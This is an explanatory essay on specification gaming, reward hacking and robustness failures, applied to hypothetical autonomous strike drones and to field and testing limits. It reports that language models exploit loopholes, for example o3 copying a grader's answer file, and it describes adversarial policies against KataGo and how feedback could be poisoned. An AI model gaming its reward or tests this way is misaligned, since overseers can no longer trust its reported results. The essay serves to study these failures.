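The best-known case of specification gaming comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but they earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

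The learning had worked correctly, since circling earned more than any normal run of the course could. DeepMind (2020) treats the case as a fault in reward shaping, because the small rewards along the way changed which policy was best. Designers can avoid this with potential-based shaping. They give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, such as the distance covered so far, and reward a move from *s* to *s*′ with γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, a boat that gains 50 points by moving forward loses them as it circles back, so a full circle earns nothing. This fixes the rewards along the way, but it doesn't help if the main score is wrong.

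In a hide-and-seek experiment, agents exploited the simulator. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams trained by self-play in an area with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders gained a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker saw any of them, and seekers got the reverse. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to drag the ramps away and lock them in place.

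The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers began to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it moved the box too. Packt Hub, a technology site, lists other exploits, including seekers that ran at a ramp by a wall at the right angle and launched themselves into the air.

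It is debatable whether box-riding counts as specification gaming. The score was sound, because the seekers did find the hiders, and the fault was in the simulated physics. Such a fault is harmless in a game, but a drone trained in a flawed simulator could learn a manoeuvre that fails in real air, and its makers might find out only when it flew. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* reports that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics.

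### A drone scored on confirmed hits

This hypothetical example shows how a weapon could score well without achieving its intended goal. Suppose engineers train the truck-hunting drone to maximise confirmed hits. After each attack, a second drone films the target, and software classifies it as destroyed or not. The table uses invented figures and values a working truck at 1, a missile launcher at 10 and an abandoned truck at 0.

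| Target | Chance of a hit | Chance of confirming a hit | Average score | Average military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher under trees | 60% | 30% | 0.18 | 6.0 |
| Working truck on an open road | 70% | 90% | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| Abandoned truck in a field | 95% | 90% | 0.86 | 0 |

Training on this score would favour the three targets in the reverse order of their military value, while headquarters would see the number of confirmed hits go up. If the engineers noticed and made a confirmed launcher worth 10 points, its average score would rise to 1.8, the highest of the three. The abandoned truck would still score higher than the working one until someone corrected that separately.

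Bad measures can also distort what people do. American officers in Vietnam whose superiors judged them by body counts had a reason to inflate the counts. But an officer knows what the measure is for and may feel uneasy about cheating, whereas a training program adjusts the system using only the score.

### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same score, so the score did not favour either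 goal.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, with a different scoring method from the original. Their agent reached the coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right reached it in 55.50%, by running into it on the way. The trained agent's small advantage could easily have come from its skill at avoiding monsters. In one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. A tester who looked only at the success rate might have concluded that the agent had learned to seek the coin, but not very well.

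Langosco and colleagues could not tell by watching whether the agents had learned to go right or to go to the wall, so they made the end wall passable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. In a separate maze test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nobody had decided that colour should matter more than shape.

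A system that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that breaks down. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept losing points, although it could observe its own score. Acting at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it only got stuck.

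### A drone that attacks movement

A second constructed example shows how a weapon could make the same mistake. Suppose engineers train the drone on 10,000 simulated scenes, each with an armed vehicle and a civilian one. They score it correctly, giving it 1 point for attacking the armed vehicle and deducting 5 for attacking the civilian one. But in every scene, the armed vehicle is moving and the civilian one is parked.

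"Attack armed vehicles" and "attack whatever moves" then both earn 10,000 points. Movement may be easier to detect in shaky footage than a gun barrel, so the drone could well learn to attack whatever moves. On its first real sortie, a column of tanks has stopped to refuel and an ambulance is driving past. The drone leaves the tanks alone and skilfully attacks the ambulance.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it, and that more randomness helped further. In the drone's case, 2% would be 200 scenes with a parked tank and a moving ambulance. "Attack whatever moves" would now earn 9,800 − 1,000, or 8,800 points, while "attack armed vehicles" would still earn 10,000, so training would favour the intended rule.

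But the engineers would first have to think of movement. The armed vehicles in their scenes might also all have hot engines or drive in daylight, and each pattern needs its own exceptions. And 2% is not always enough. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then spread the cheese over a gradually larger area. The agent kept using location as a guide until that area was quite large.

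Armstrong and colleagues tried asking a person instead. Their company's software compared pictures from the new CoinRun levels with those from training and produced two candidate scores, one for reaching the right-hand side and one for getting the coin. After a person picked the coin, further training raised the agent's success rate, but only to 71.70%. A drone maker could similarly ask an officer whether "moving" or "armed" was the intended criterion, if it had footage of the new conditions before the drone fought in them.

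### Reward hacking in current models

The boat race, hide-and-seek and CoinRun examples, which date from 2016 to 2021, are old by the standards of AI and involved agents that could only play one game. Most recent measurements are of language models that write code and use software tools, for which researchers usually call specification gaming "reward hacking". These models don't fly drones, and their rates of reward hacking don't indicate how often a weapon would misbehave, but the measurements do show that the problem persists in much more capable systems.

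In 2025 the evaluation group METR reported reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 and similar behaviour by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) then tested 13 models on long tasks that they could solve honestly but that also offered shortcuts. The share of runs in which a model used an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, o3 had to pick certain records out of a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. It instead found a file containing the grader's answers and copied them, which took two steps.

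DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and early training as R1-Zero, but its makers relied much less on reinforcement learning afterwards. Its reward hacking rate was 0.6%. This is good evidence that heavy reinforcement learning encourages reward hacking, but not proof, because the models' later training also differed in other ways.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text-based games, such as a hidden file with the solution, so that a program could detect every use of them. The 12 models tested used these loopholes at an average rate of 17.2%, with 8.5% for GPT-5.4 and 9.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are higher than many of Thaman's, but the tasks and loopholes were different, so the comparison does not show that newer models cheat more. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against pooling such rates because of such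 differences.

Closing the loopholes has worked best so far. When Thaman restricted access to the grader's files and checked each step more strictly, the average rate of cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks that models solved barely changed. Telling models not to cheat is less effective. Roth and colleagues found that an explicit ban lowered the rate but did not eliminate cheating. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that prohibitions during training delayed and reduced reward hacking but did not prevent it.

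Models exploit loopholes more often when tasks are harder. On harder versions of Thaman's tasks with the same loopholes, R1-Zero's exploit rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and none of the 13 models exploited them less often. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the answers from the environment, and nearly every coding model still searched for them on hard tasks. OpenAI also published a series of cases in 2026 in which its agents had misbehaved.

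If the effect of difficulty carries over to weapons, engineers should be most suspicious of good scores on nearly impossible tasks. A drone that suddenly scores well at finding camouflaged launchers may have found something easier that the software mistakes for a launcher.

### The drone that "killed its operator"

In 2023 many people believed that specification gaming had made a simulated military drone turn on its own side. That May, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had told a London conference about a drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites. It killed its operator because the operator sometimes told it not to attack. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to give it orders. The Irish Times' *AI-controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023)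 was one of many reports that presented this as a simulated test.

No such test had taken place. An Air Force spokesperson said on 2 June that it was "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation", according to Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference and published the original summary, added a correction in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". He said the thought experiment came from outside the military, but Full Fact could not establish its source, according to *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible.

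The hypothetical shows how penalizing one harmful action can lead a system to choose another. Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on three. Obeying earns 70 points, while killing the operator and then attacking all ten sites earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator reduces the second score to 50, so obeying becomes the better choice. But destroying the tower instead carries no penalty, so the drone can still earn 100.

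But a thought experiment cannot show whether, or how often, real training would produce such a drone. The simulator would have to contain an operator and a tower that the drone could attack, and the drone would have to attack them during training and score more as a result. The drone would also have to be allowed to fire when it hears nothing from the operator. In Hamilton's account, a human was supposed to give the final authorisation. If the drone had needed that approval to fire, killing the operator would have left it with no points.

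### Penalties, forbidden actions and narrow tasks

Engineers can prevent some of this with ordinary methods, such as penalties. Baker and colleagues took 10 points from any hide-and-seek agent that strayed too far from the play area. Without such a penalty, hiders occasionally learned to pick up a box and run away with it indefinitely. But penalties can be too small, as Selmonaj and colleagues found when their simulated fighters kept leaving the permitted area in exchange for many small rewards.

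Forbidding an action is stronger than penalising it. If software outside the learned policy blocks the warhead beyond a line on the map, the system cannot strike there, however many points a strike would earn. This suits rules that a computer can check reliably, such as limits on position. A ban on attacking ambulances works only when the software recognises them.

Narrow tasks help because they leave a system fewer ways to go wrong, as with a ship's gun that can only fire at fast objects coming towards it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a paper from 2022, offers some theoretical support for this. It calls a score and a true aim "unhackable" if no change of policy can improve one while harming the other. Non-trivial pairs of this kind always exist when a system can choose only from a finite set of policies, but the result does not guarantee that the score an engineer writes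 down is part of such a pair.

Engineers can also build a limit into the training objective itself. They define a cost *c* for each step, alongside the reward *r*, and look for the policy that does the following:

maximise E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …] subject to E[*c*₀ + γ*c*₁ + γ²*c*₂ + …] ≤ *d*

Here E means the average over many sorties, and *d* is the highest average *c* that the engineers will accept. Suppose *r* counts the trucks a drone destroys, *c* counts the civilian vehicles it hits, and training can choose among three policies. This example uses invented figures and leaves out discounting.

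| Policy | Trucks destroyed per 100 sorties | Civilian vehicles hit per 100 sorties |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 50 | 5 |
| Careful | 40 | 1 |
| Timid | 25 | 0 |

If the limit is one civilian vehicle per 100 sorties, the careful policy wins. With an ordinary penalty, the engineers would have to guess the right size. If the penalty for each civilian vehicle equalled the reward for one truck, the reckless policy would win by 45 to 39. If it equalled the reward for 20 trucks, the timid policy would win. A constrained objective has the advantage of letting a commander state the acceptable harm directly, though any figure above zero may be hard to defend in public.

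The limit applies to an average, so it would also allow a policy that hit ten cars in a queue on one sortie in every 1,000. It also covers only the harms that somebody listed. A fourth policy might destroy 45 trucks and hit one civilian vehicle per 100 sorties because it has learned to bring down electricity pylons across the road and attack the trucks that stop. Losing the pylons would cut power to several villages. But nobody listed damage to pylons as a harm, so this policy would meet the limit, beat the careful one and become the best solution.

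Somebody also has to measure the harms on the list. A simulator records which vehicles are civilian, but outside a simulator, software or a person has to judge this from real footage. If the software mistakes 40% of the civilian vehicles that the drone hits for military ones, a measured rate of one civilian vehicle hit per 100 sorties means the true rate is about 1.7. Further training on those measurements would favour attacks on the civilian vehicles that the software misclassifies, because those attacks count as successes and incur no penalty.

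Constraining the objective is even less effective against goal misgeneralisation. The drone that attacks whatever moves would have met the strictest limit on attacking civilian vehicles throughout its training, because all the civilian vehicles were parked.

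## Unfamiliar conditions, deceptive enemies and learning in the field

The drone that attacked whatever moved failed because its training had never included parked tanks or moving ambulances. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system is trained in and those it is used in. It can lead a system to pursue the wrong goal competently, as that drone did, or make it worse at its task.

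A drone that learned to recognise trucks from footage of one dry summer could meet many conditions by January that the footage didn't show. Snow hides the edges of a bonnet, and a low sun throws shadows longer than the vehicle. If the front moves from farmland into a town, walls partly hide most trucks from the camera. A cracked lens puts the same bright line across every picture. An enemy short of trucks might start to carry ammunition in vans and on motorcycles. Civilians in a war also behave in ways that few collections of pictures include. They drive at night without headlights, strap mattresses to the roof and leave in long columns, which may look more like a military convoy than ordinary traffic.

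A soldier who saw mattresses on the roofs might hesitate. The software's confidence score is a poor substitute for that hesitation, because neural networks often give high scores to objects unlike anything in their training data.

According to CSIS, Ukrainian drones typically recognise a target in combat at a range of one kilometre, about half their maximum recognition range in optimal conditions.

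### The same recogniser on a different road

A recogniser's alarms can become much less reliable even if its error rates on military and other vehicles stay the same. Suppose it detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of others. Engineers test it on 1,000 vehicles, half of them military, and the army then uses it on a road where only 10 in 1,000 vehicles are military.

| | Test set | Road |
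|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 500 | 10 |
| Other vehicles | 500 | 990 |
| Correct alarms | 475 | 9.5 |
| False alarms | 25 | 49.5 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 95% | 16% |

On the road the recogniser raises about 59 alarms, of which about 9.5 are right. A drone with orders to attack the first match would therefore hit something other than a military vehicle about five times in six. The recogniser has not changed, but the traffic has. If *p* is the military share of the traffic, *t* the share of military vehicles that the recogniser finds and *f* the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are right is

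*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Finding more of the military vehicles would barely help. Even if the recogniser found all ten, only 17% of its alarms would be right. To get back to 95% on this road, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.05%.

They could also require two looks at each vehicle. If the errors were independent, this would wrongly flag only 0.25% of other vehicles, and 78% of alarms would be right. But two frames of the same van, taken a second apart, are nearly identical, so whatever caused the first mistake will probably cause the second. Using a heat camera for one of the looks would make the errors more independent, but not fully, since a delivery van also has a hot engine.

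A manufacturer may advertise a weapon as "95% accurate", but a commander also needs to know what mix of military and civilian traffic it will encounter. That mix may change overnight when an army pulls back and civilians return to the road.

### The simulator gap

Most systems trained by reinforcement learning also practise in a simulator that differs from reality in ways nobody intended. Heron's dogfighting agent, for example, had perfect position data. Suppose a simulator has a smaller flaw and leaves out a 50-millisecond delay between a drone's camera and its motors. A drone closing at 25 metres a second travels 1.25 metres in that time, about half the width of a truck. A policy that learned to make its last correction at the latest possible moment would make it too late.

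The usual remedy, called domain randomisation, is to vary the simulator's settings at random. In one practice flight the drone weighs 1.8 kilograms, the wind is calm and the delay is 20 milliseconds. In the next it weighs 2.4 kilograms, with a gusting crosswind and a delay of 80 milliseconds. Exploiting one exact setting no longer produces a high score, so training favours behaviour that works across the whole range. If the range is wide enough, real conditions fall within it. In 2019 OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand, entirely in simulation, to solve a Rubik's Cube. The real hand succeeded about 60% of the time with easier scrambles and 20% with the hardest.

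Some methods replace the random variation with an opponent. *ASGARD* (2026), a paper on protecting drone controllers, describes a method in which a second learning system pushes on the body of the one being trained, to imitate errors in the simulated mass or friction. Another method trains a drone's controller to cope with false sensor readings. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a third, MAESTRO, which chooses the surroundings and the opponent together. Choosing them together makes sense for combat, because a program flying an aircraft might handle strong opponents in clear air and weak ones in fog, but not strong ones in fog.

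Engineers can easily include stronger wind in training, but they can't add evacuees by adjusting a setting. Training a policy to work at every possible weight and delay also often makes it perform less well at the actual ones.

### Opponents that search for weaknesses

Unlike bad weather, an enemy deliberately seeks out the conditions in which a drone fails. An adversarial policy is a way of acting found by searching for an opponent's learned weaknesses, and it need not be good at anything except exploiting them.

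In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues searched for such weaknesses in simulated humanoid robots that had learned simple sports by self-play. They stopped each victim from learning further and treated it as part of the attacker's surroundings, so they could train the attacker by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning. The attacker could observe the victim's actions but had no access to its parameters.

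In one game, a runner has to cross a line that a blocker defends. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. An attacker playing as the blocker won 86% of the time by falling to the ground in a contorted position and never standing up. It had received less than 3% as much training as the runner. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the attacker in 99% of games but lost more often to a normal blocker. The attacker had therefore been winning because of what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it.

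The runner failed only when a search had selected the blocker's strange posture. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp were also unlike anything in the runner's training, but they won less than 1% of games. An engineer who tried a few odd opponents by hand could easily have concluded that the runner was robust.

Gleave and colleagues then retrained the victims against their attackers. This worked against those attackers, but another search found a new one, which did physically interfere with the victim.

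### KataGo

Those robots were not especially good at sport, so a much stronger system might have resisted. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest public program for Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo is far stronger than any person. Shin Jinseo, the world's best professional, received a two-stone head start and extra time in an official match against it in 2026, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

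Wang and colleagues' first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a KataGo that did not look ahead, and was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo. The researchers then forbade early passes and trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. This attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions for each move.

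The attacking programs lose to amateur players. Expert players have learned the ring trick and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman Go programs.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions containing such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two of their own. One was nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and the other was a new program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The table gives the win rates of attackers they trained afresh against each defence. "Search" is roughly the number of positions the defender examined per move.

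| Defence | Attacker's wins, with the defender's search |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 version) | 91% at 512; another attacker won 65% at 4,096 |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% at 512; another attacker won 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 |

Each retrained defender could beat the attacks it had practised against. But nearly all the new attacks were variations on the ring, with a different shape or a different group inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, whereas KataGo had apparently learned each one nearly from scratch. The attacker that won 91% of its games had found a new weakness, a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

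The defences did make attacks harder, and search helped a great deal in some cases. One attacker won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. A drone with a cheap chip and half a second to react usually cannot do that much search, whereas a Go program can spend several seconds on it.

Changing the network has had mixed results. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the older type of network with a transformer, and the attack's success rate fell from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues and did not train a new attacker against the new network. Practice from ring positions had also appeared completely successful when tested without a new attacker.

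KataGo's developers began switching it to transformer networks in August 2026 and report that these are stronger than all the earlier networks. Nobody appears to have published a new attack on them. Tseng and colleagues' result gives little reason to expect that the switch alone has removed the weakness.

### Why strength did not protect it

KataGo became strong by playing copies of itself, and because good players seldom build large rings of stones, it rarely met them in training. Suppose a flaw decides one self-play game in 100,000. Correcting it would raise the program's win rate by a thousandth of a percentage point, so training does little to correct it. But an attacker that steers every game towards the flaw can win nearly all of them. Ordinary strength is an average over the opponents a system usually meets, so a strong system can still lose to an attacker that looks for the opponent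 it handles worst.

The same reasoning applies to a combat policy trained by self-play, but an enemy would find the search for weaknesses harder than the Go researchers did. The researchers could run KataGo as often as they liked, in a game whose rules are fully known. An enemy army would first need a working copy of the software, which it could perhaps get from unexploded drones like those that Ukrainian specialists have examined. It would then need a good simulator of the battlefield, and would face its own gap between simulation and reality. A truck driver trying to confuse the system would also have fewer unusual actions to choose from than a Go player has moves.

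Patching each weakness as it appears may not keep defenders ahead of attackers. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, argues that defences usually answer one specific attack, while an attacker needs only one undefended route. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) found a similar pattern in robots, with attackers and defenders taking turns for eight rounds on a driving robot and a humanoid one. New attacks defeated old defences, countermeasures recovered some of the losses, and certain failures persisted to the end. In the fifth and sixth rounds, the attacks shifted to targeting the new defences themselves.

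### Paint, decoys and false signals in Ukraine

In June 2026, photographs on social media showed Russian military trucks painted with black and white stripes. Experts told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that the paint was probably meant to confuse recognition software on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, said the stripes push a truck "out of distribution", meaning it no longer resembles the pictures the software learned from.

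The stripes do not hide a truck from a person and may well make it easier to spot. They make sense only for an army that fears software more than pilots. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) notes that remote operators still fly the drones on this battlefield, so the stripes may have come slightly too early.

Nobody has published a measurement of how well the striped camouflage works. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) quotes an analyst who said this depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on whether the drone also has a heat camera, which paint may not affect. Humphreys expected any one pattern to work only briefly. Engineers would need thousands of pictures of striped trucks to retrain the software, after which the Russians could change the pattern. Swirled patterns had already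 appeared by then. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence innovation platform, said Russia was continuously testing new camouflage and Ukraine was adapting, but gave no details.

If the paint works, it could also increase the danger to civilians. On the road with 10 military vehicles in 1,000, if stripes cut the share of military vehicles that the recogniser finds from 95% to 50%, it would find only five of them while still wrongly flagging 49.5 other vehicles. Only 9% of its alarms would then be right. A drone that keeps searching until it finds a match would therefore be more likely to hit a civilian vehicle.

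Decoys produce alarms where there is nothing of value. UNITED24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* describes dummies with built-in heat sources that look like real vehicles through a heat camera. SOFX's *Russia’s Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* (2026) reports that on 26 January 2026 a Russian BM-35 attack drone flew about 125 miles beyond the front and hit a full-size model of an F-16 at a Ukrainian airfield. The published account does not establish whether software or a person chose the target. Dummies have fooled people in every modern war, so a hit on a decoy is weak evidence about machine recognition unless investigators know whether a person or software made the mistake.

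In 2023, Russia laid car tyres across the wings of parked strategic bombers. American defence officials later cited this as a simple physical change that can interfere with software that identifies targets from images, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*.

Spoofing, or sending false signals, has mainly affected navigation. A false satellite signal can make a drone miscalculate its position by kilometres. Ukrainian long-range drones therefore compare the ground below with stored images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry says the system can also distinguish decoys from real equipment by their shape, surface texture and heat. Checking several properties should make a convincing decoy more expensive, but the ministry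 gave no error rates.

These tricks have generally used up some weapons and forced both sides to keep collecting new pictures. There is no public evidence that any of them has defeated automatic recognition for long.

### The case for learning in the field

An enemy can practise against a frozen model without the model changing in response. Gleave and colleagues considered this scenario realistic because makers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defending model might do better if it updated itself while an attacker was still looking for a weakness.

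Learning in the field is also attractive because it is fast. If striped trucks appear on Monday morning, a drone that learned in the field might recognise them by the afternoon, instead of waiting for a workshop to collect pictures and send out a new version. Drones without a radio link could adapt even though they can't send video home. An aircraft that has lost part of a wing can't wait for an update. In the 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 whose neural network adjusted the controls in flight to compensate for simulated damage.

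That last use is the easiest to defend, because the aircraft can measure its own mistakes. If the software predicts that a rudder movement will turn the nose by two degrees and the sensors record only one, the difference is the training signal. This signal arrives within a fraction of a second, and an enemy can hardly falsify it.

A drone learning in the field has no reliable signal of whether its targeting was correct. It needs one to adjust its image recogniser, its estimate of which targets are worth attacking, or the policy that decides how to approach them. An operator could correct it, but only over a radio link that the drone may not have. Film of the target after an attack can show that something burned, but a burnt-out delivery van looks much like a burnt-out army truck. Without outside feedback, the drone can only treat its own confident guesses as correct.

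### How feedback reinforces a mistake

The recogniser on the civilian road could get worse by learning this way. It raises about 59 alarms per 1,000 vehicles, and about 50 of them are false. If the drone saves a picture from each alarm as a new example of a military vehicle, those 50 will be mislabelled. Training on them makes the recogniser more likely to flag similar vans and buses, which adds more wrong examples. If the drone also saved pictures of the military vehicles it missed, it would label them as ordinary traffic.

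Feedback can mislead even if every label is correct. Suppose two roads carry equal numbers of trucks, and a reusable drone finds a truck on the eastern road on its first day. It then learns to search that road, so it finds more trucks there and collects no evidence about the western one. After a month, its records would seem to show that the enemy uses only the eastern road.

An enemy could produce such errors on purpose. Suppose a reusable drone keeps an estimate *v* of how often attacks on trucks succeed, and after each attack replaces it with

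*v* + *a*(*r* − *v*)

where *r* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *a* sets how quickly it learns. The estimate starts at 0.8, and the drone stops attacking trucks when it falls below 0.3. The enemy puts out steel dummies that look like trucks and survive every hit. If *a* is 0.1, ten failures in a row are enough to make the drone leave all trucks alone. If *a* is 0.01, it takes 98.

A slow learner would be safer against this trick, but it would be just as slow to notice a real change. If the enemy had fitted its trucks with effective armour, the fast learner would waste ten attacks before it stopped, and the slow one would waste 98. The drone records the same ten failures whether it attacks armoured trucks or dummies, so no choice of *a* can make it learn quickly from the armour and slowly from the dummies. Distinguishing the two cases requires someone to find out why the attacks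 failed.

Staged successes could be worse. An enemy that wanted to discredit the drone's owner could let the drone destroy a row of derelict delivery vans, and the drone would record each one as a valuable hit.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an imperfect civilian precedent. Microsoft designed it to learn from conversations on Twitter, released it in March 2016, and withdrew it within a day, after users had coordinated to make it post abuse. Some of the posts just repeated users' words on command, so learning was only part of the problem. But Microsoft had tested Tay before the release and had not anticipated that attack.

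### Whether any weapon in service does this

The published accounts of drones in Ukraine and Russia describe models that people retrain centrally and then send out. Even Kronshtadt's Mushtra-E would do the retraining on a unit's computers rather than on the drone. None of the accounts describes a weapon that changes its own target recognition or tactics while in use.

Most attack drones would gain little from learning in the field. They destroy themselves in their first attack, so anything they learned from it would be lost unless they could first send it to other drones. Learning in the field makes more sense for aircraft that return, such as the uncrewed fighters that several air forces are planning, and for groups of drones that share what they learn.

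An army might keep a weapon that learns in the field secret, but perhaps not for long once it was used in combat. If investigators recovered two drones with the same software version but different learned parameters, and could rule out damage, they would have strong evidence that the drones had been learning.

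## Why testing cannot rule out surprises

An army would have to keep retesting a drone that learned in the field, because the drone would keep changing. A model that no longer learns doesn't need this repeated testing, but it can still pass every test and then behave in ways its owners didn't expect.

### Four kinds of evidence

Testers can fly the truck-hunting drone in a simulator, run its software on recorded footage, fly it on a test range, and watch what happens when a few units use it in the field.

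A simulator can run thousands of attacks overnight, including ones that nobody could stage safely. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) told Congress that it needed a simulator to finish testing the F-35 fighter because it could not reproduce dense enemy defences in the open air. But a simulator contains only what its programmers put in. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's latest annual report, says that rival powers develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated models of them.

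Short simulations can also miss behaviour that appears late. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) put three language models in charge of targeting in 90 simulated crises. All three chose some civilian targets, and an index of the civilian harm they accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A tester who stopped after the early turns would have underestimated the harm. These models are now old, and armies consider such models for planning, not for steering drones.

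Recorded footage shows the mud, glare and cracked lenses that simulators tend to leave out, and testers can run a new version of the software on 100,000 old pictures in minutes. However, a recording does not respond to the software's decisions. If the software decides to turn left, the camera in the footage still flies straight on. Recordings are therefore a good test of an image recogniser but a poor test of a policy that decides how to manoeuvre. They also become less reliable with reuse, because engineers who choose between versions by their scores on the same pictures will gradually favour versions that happen to suit those pictures.

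Testing on a range exposes a weapon to real wind, radio interference and delays between camera and motor. But safety, secrecy and cost limit what testers can do there, and no test can include a crowd of frightened evacuees. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible".

Limited use in the field tests a weapon against a real enemy and among real civilians. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, now plans to collect data from early versions of weapons already in use by military units. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, had also called for testing to continue after a weapon is bought. This is sensible, but mistakes at this stage hurt people, and the weapon's owners learn of them only if somebody sees them.

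### What a clean record proves

Suppose the drone fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record reasonably well, statisticians ask when such a record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is lower.

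| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 19% | 1,900 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

(For 14 trials, 3/*n* is a little too high, so the table gives the exact figure.)

A weapon that completes 300 trials without a failure could still have a 1% failure rate, or about 100 failures in 10,000 uses. That rate would be excellent if each failure wasted a drone, but terrible if each one set a bus on fire. The true rate may be far below 1%, but it would take more than 300 trials to show that.

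Showing that a drone's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the total needed to about 474,000. If engineers update the drone every two weeks and testers start again each time, the testers need to run more than 21,000 trials a day. At 15 minutes per flight, they would have to keep about 220 drones in the air day and night.

A simulator could manage that easily, but the result would then describe the drone's failure rate in the simulator.

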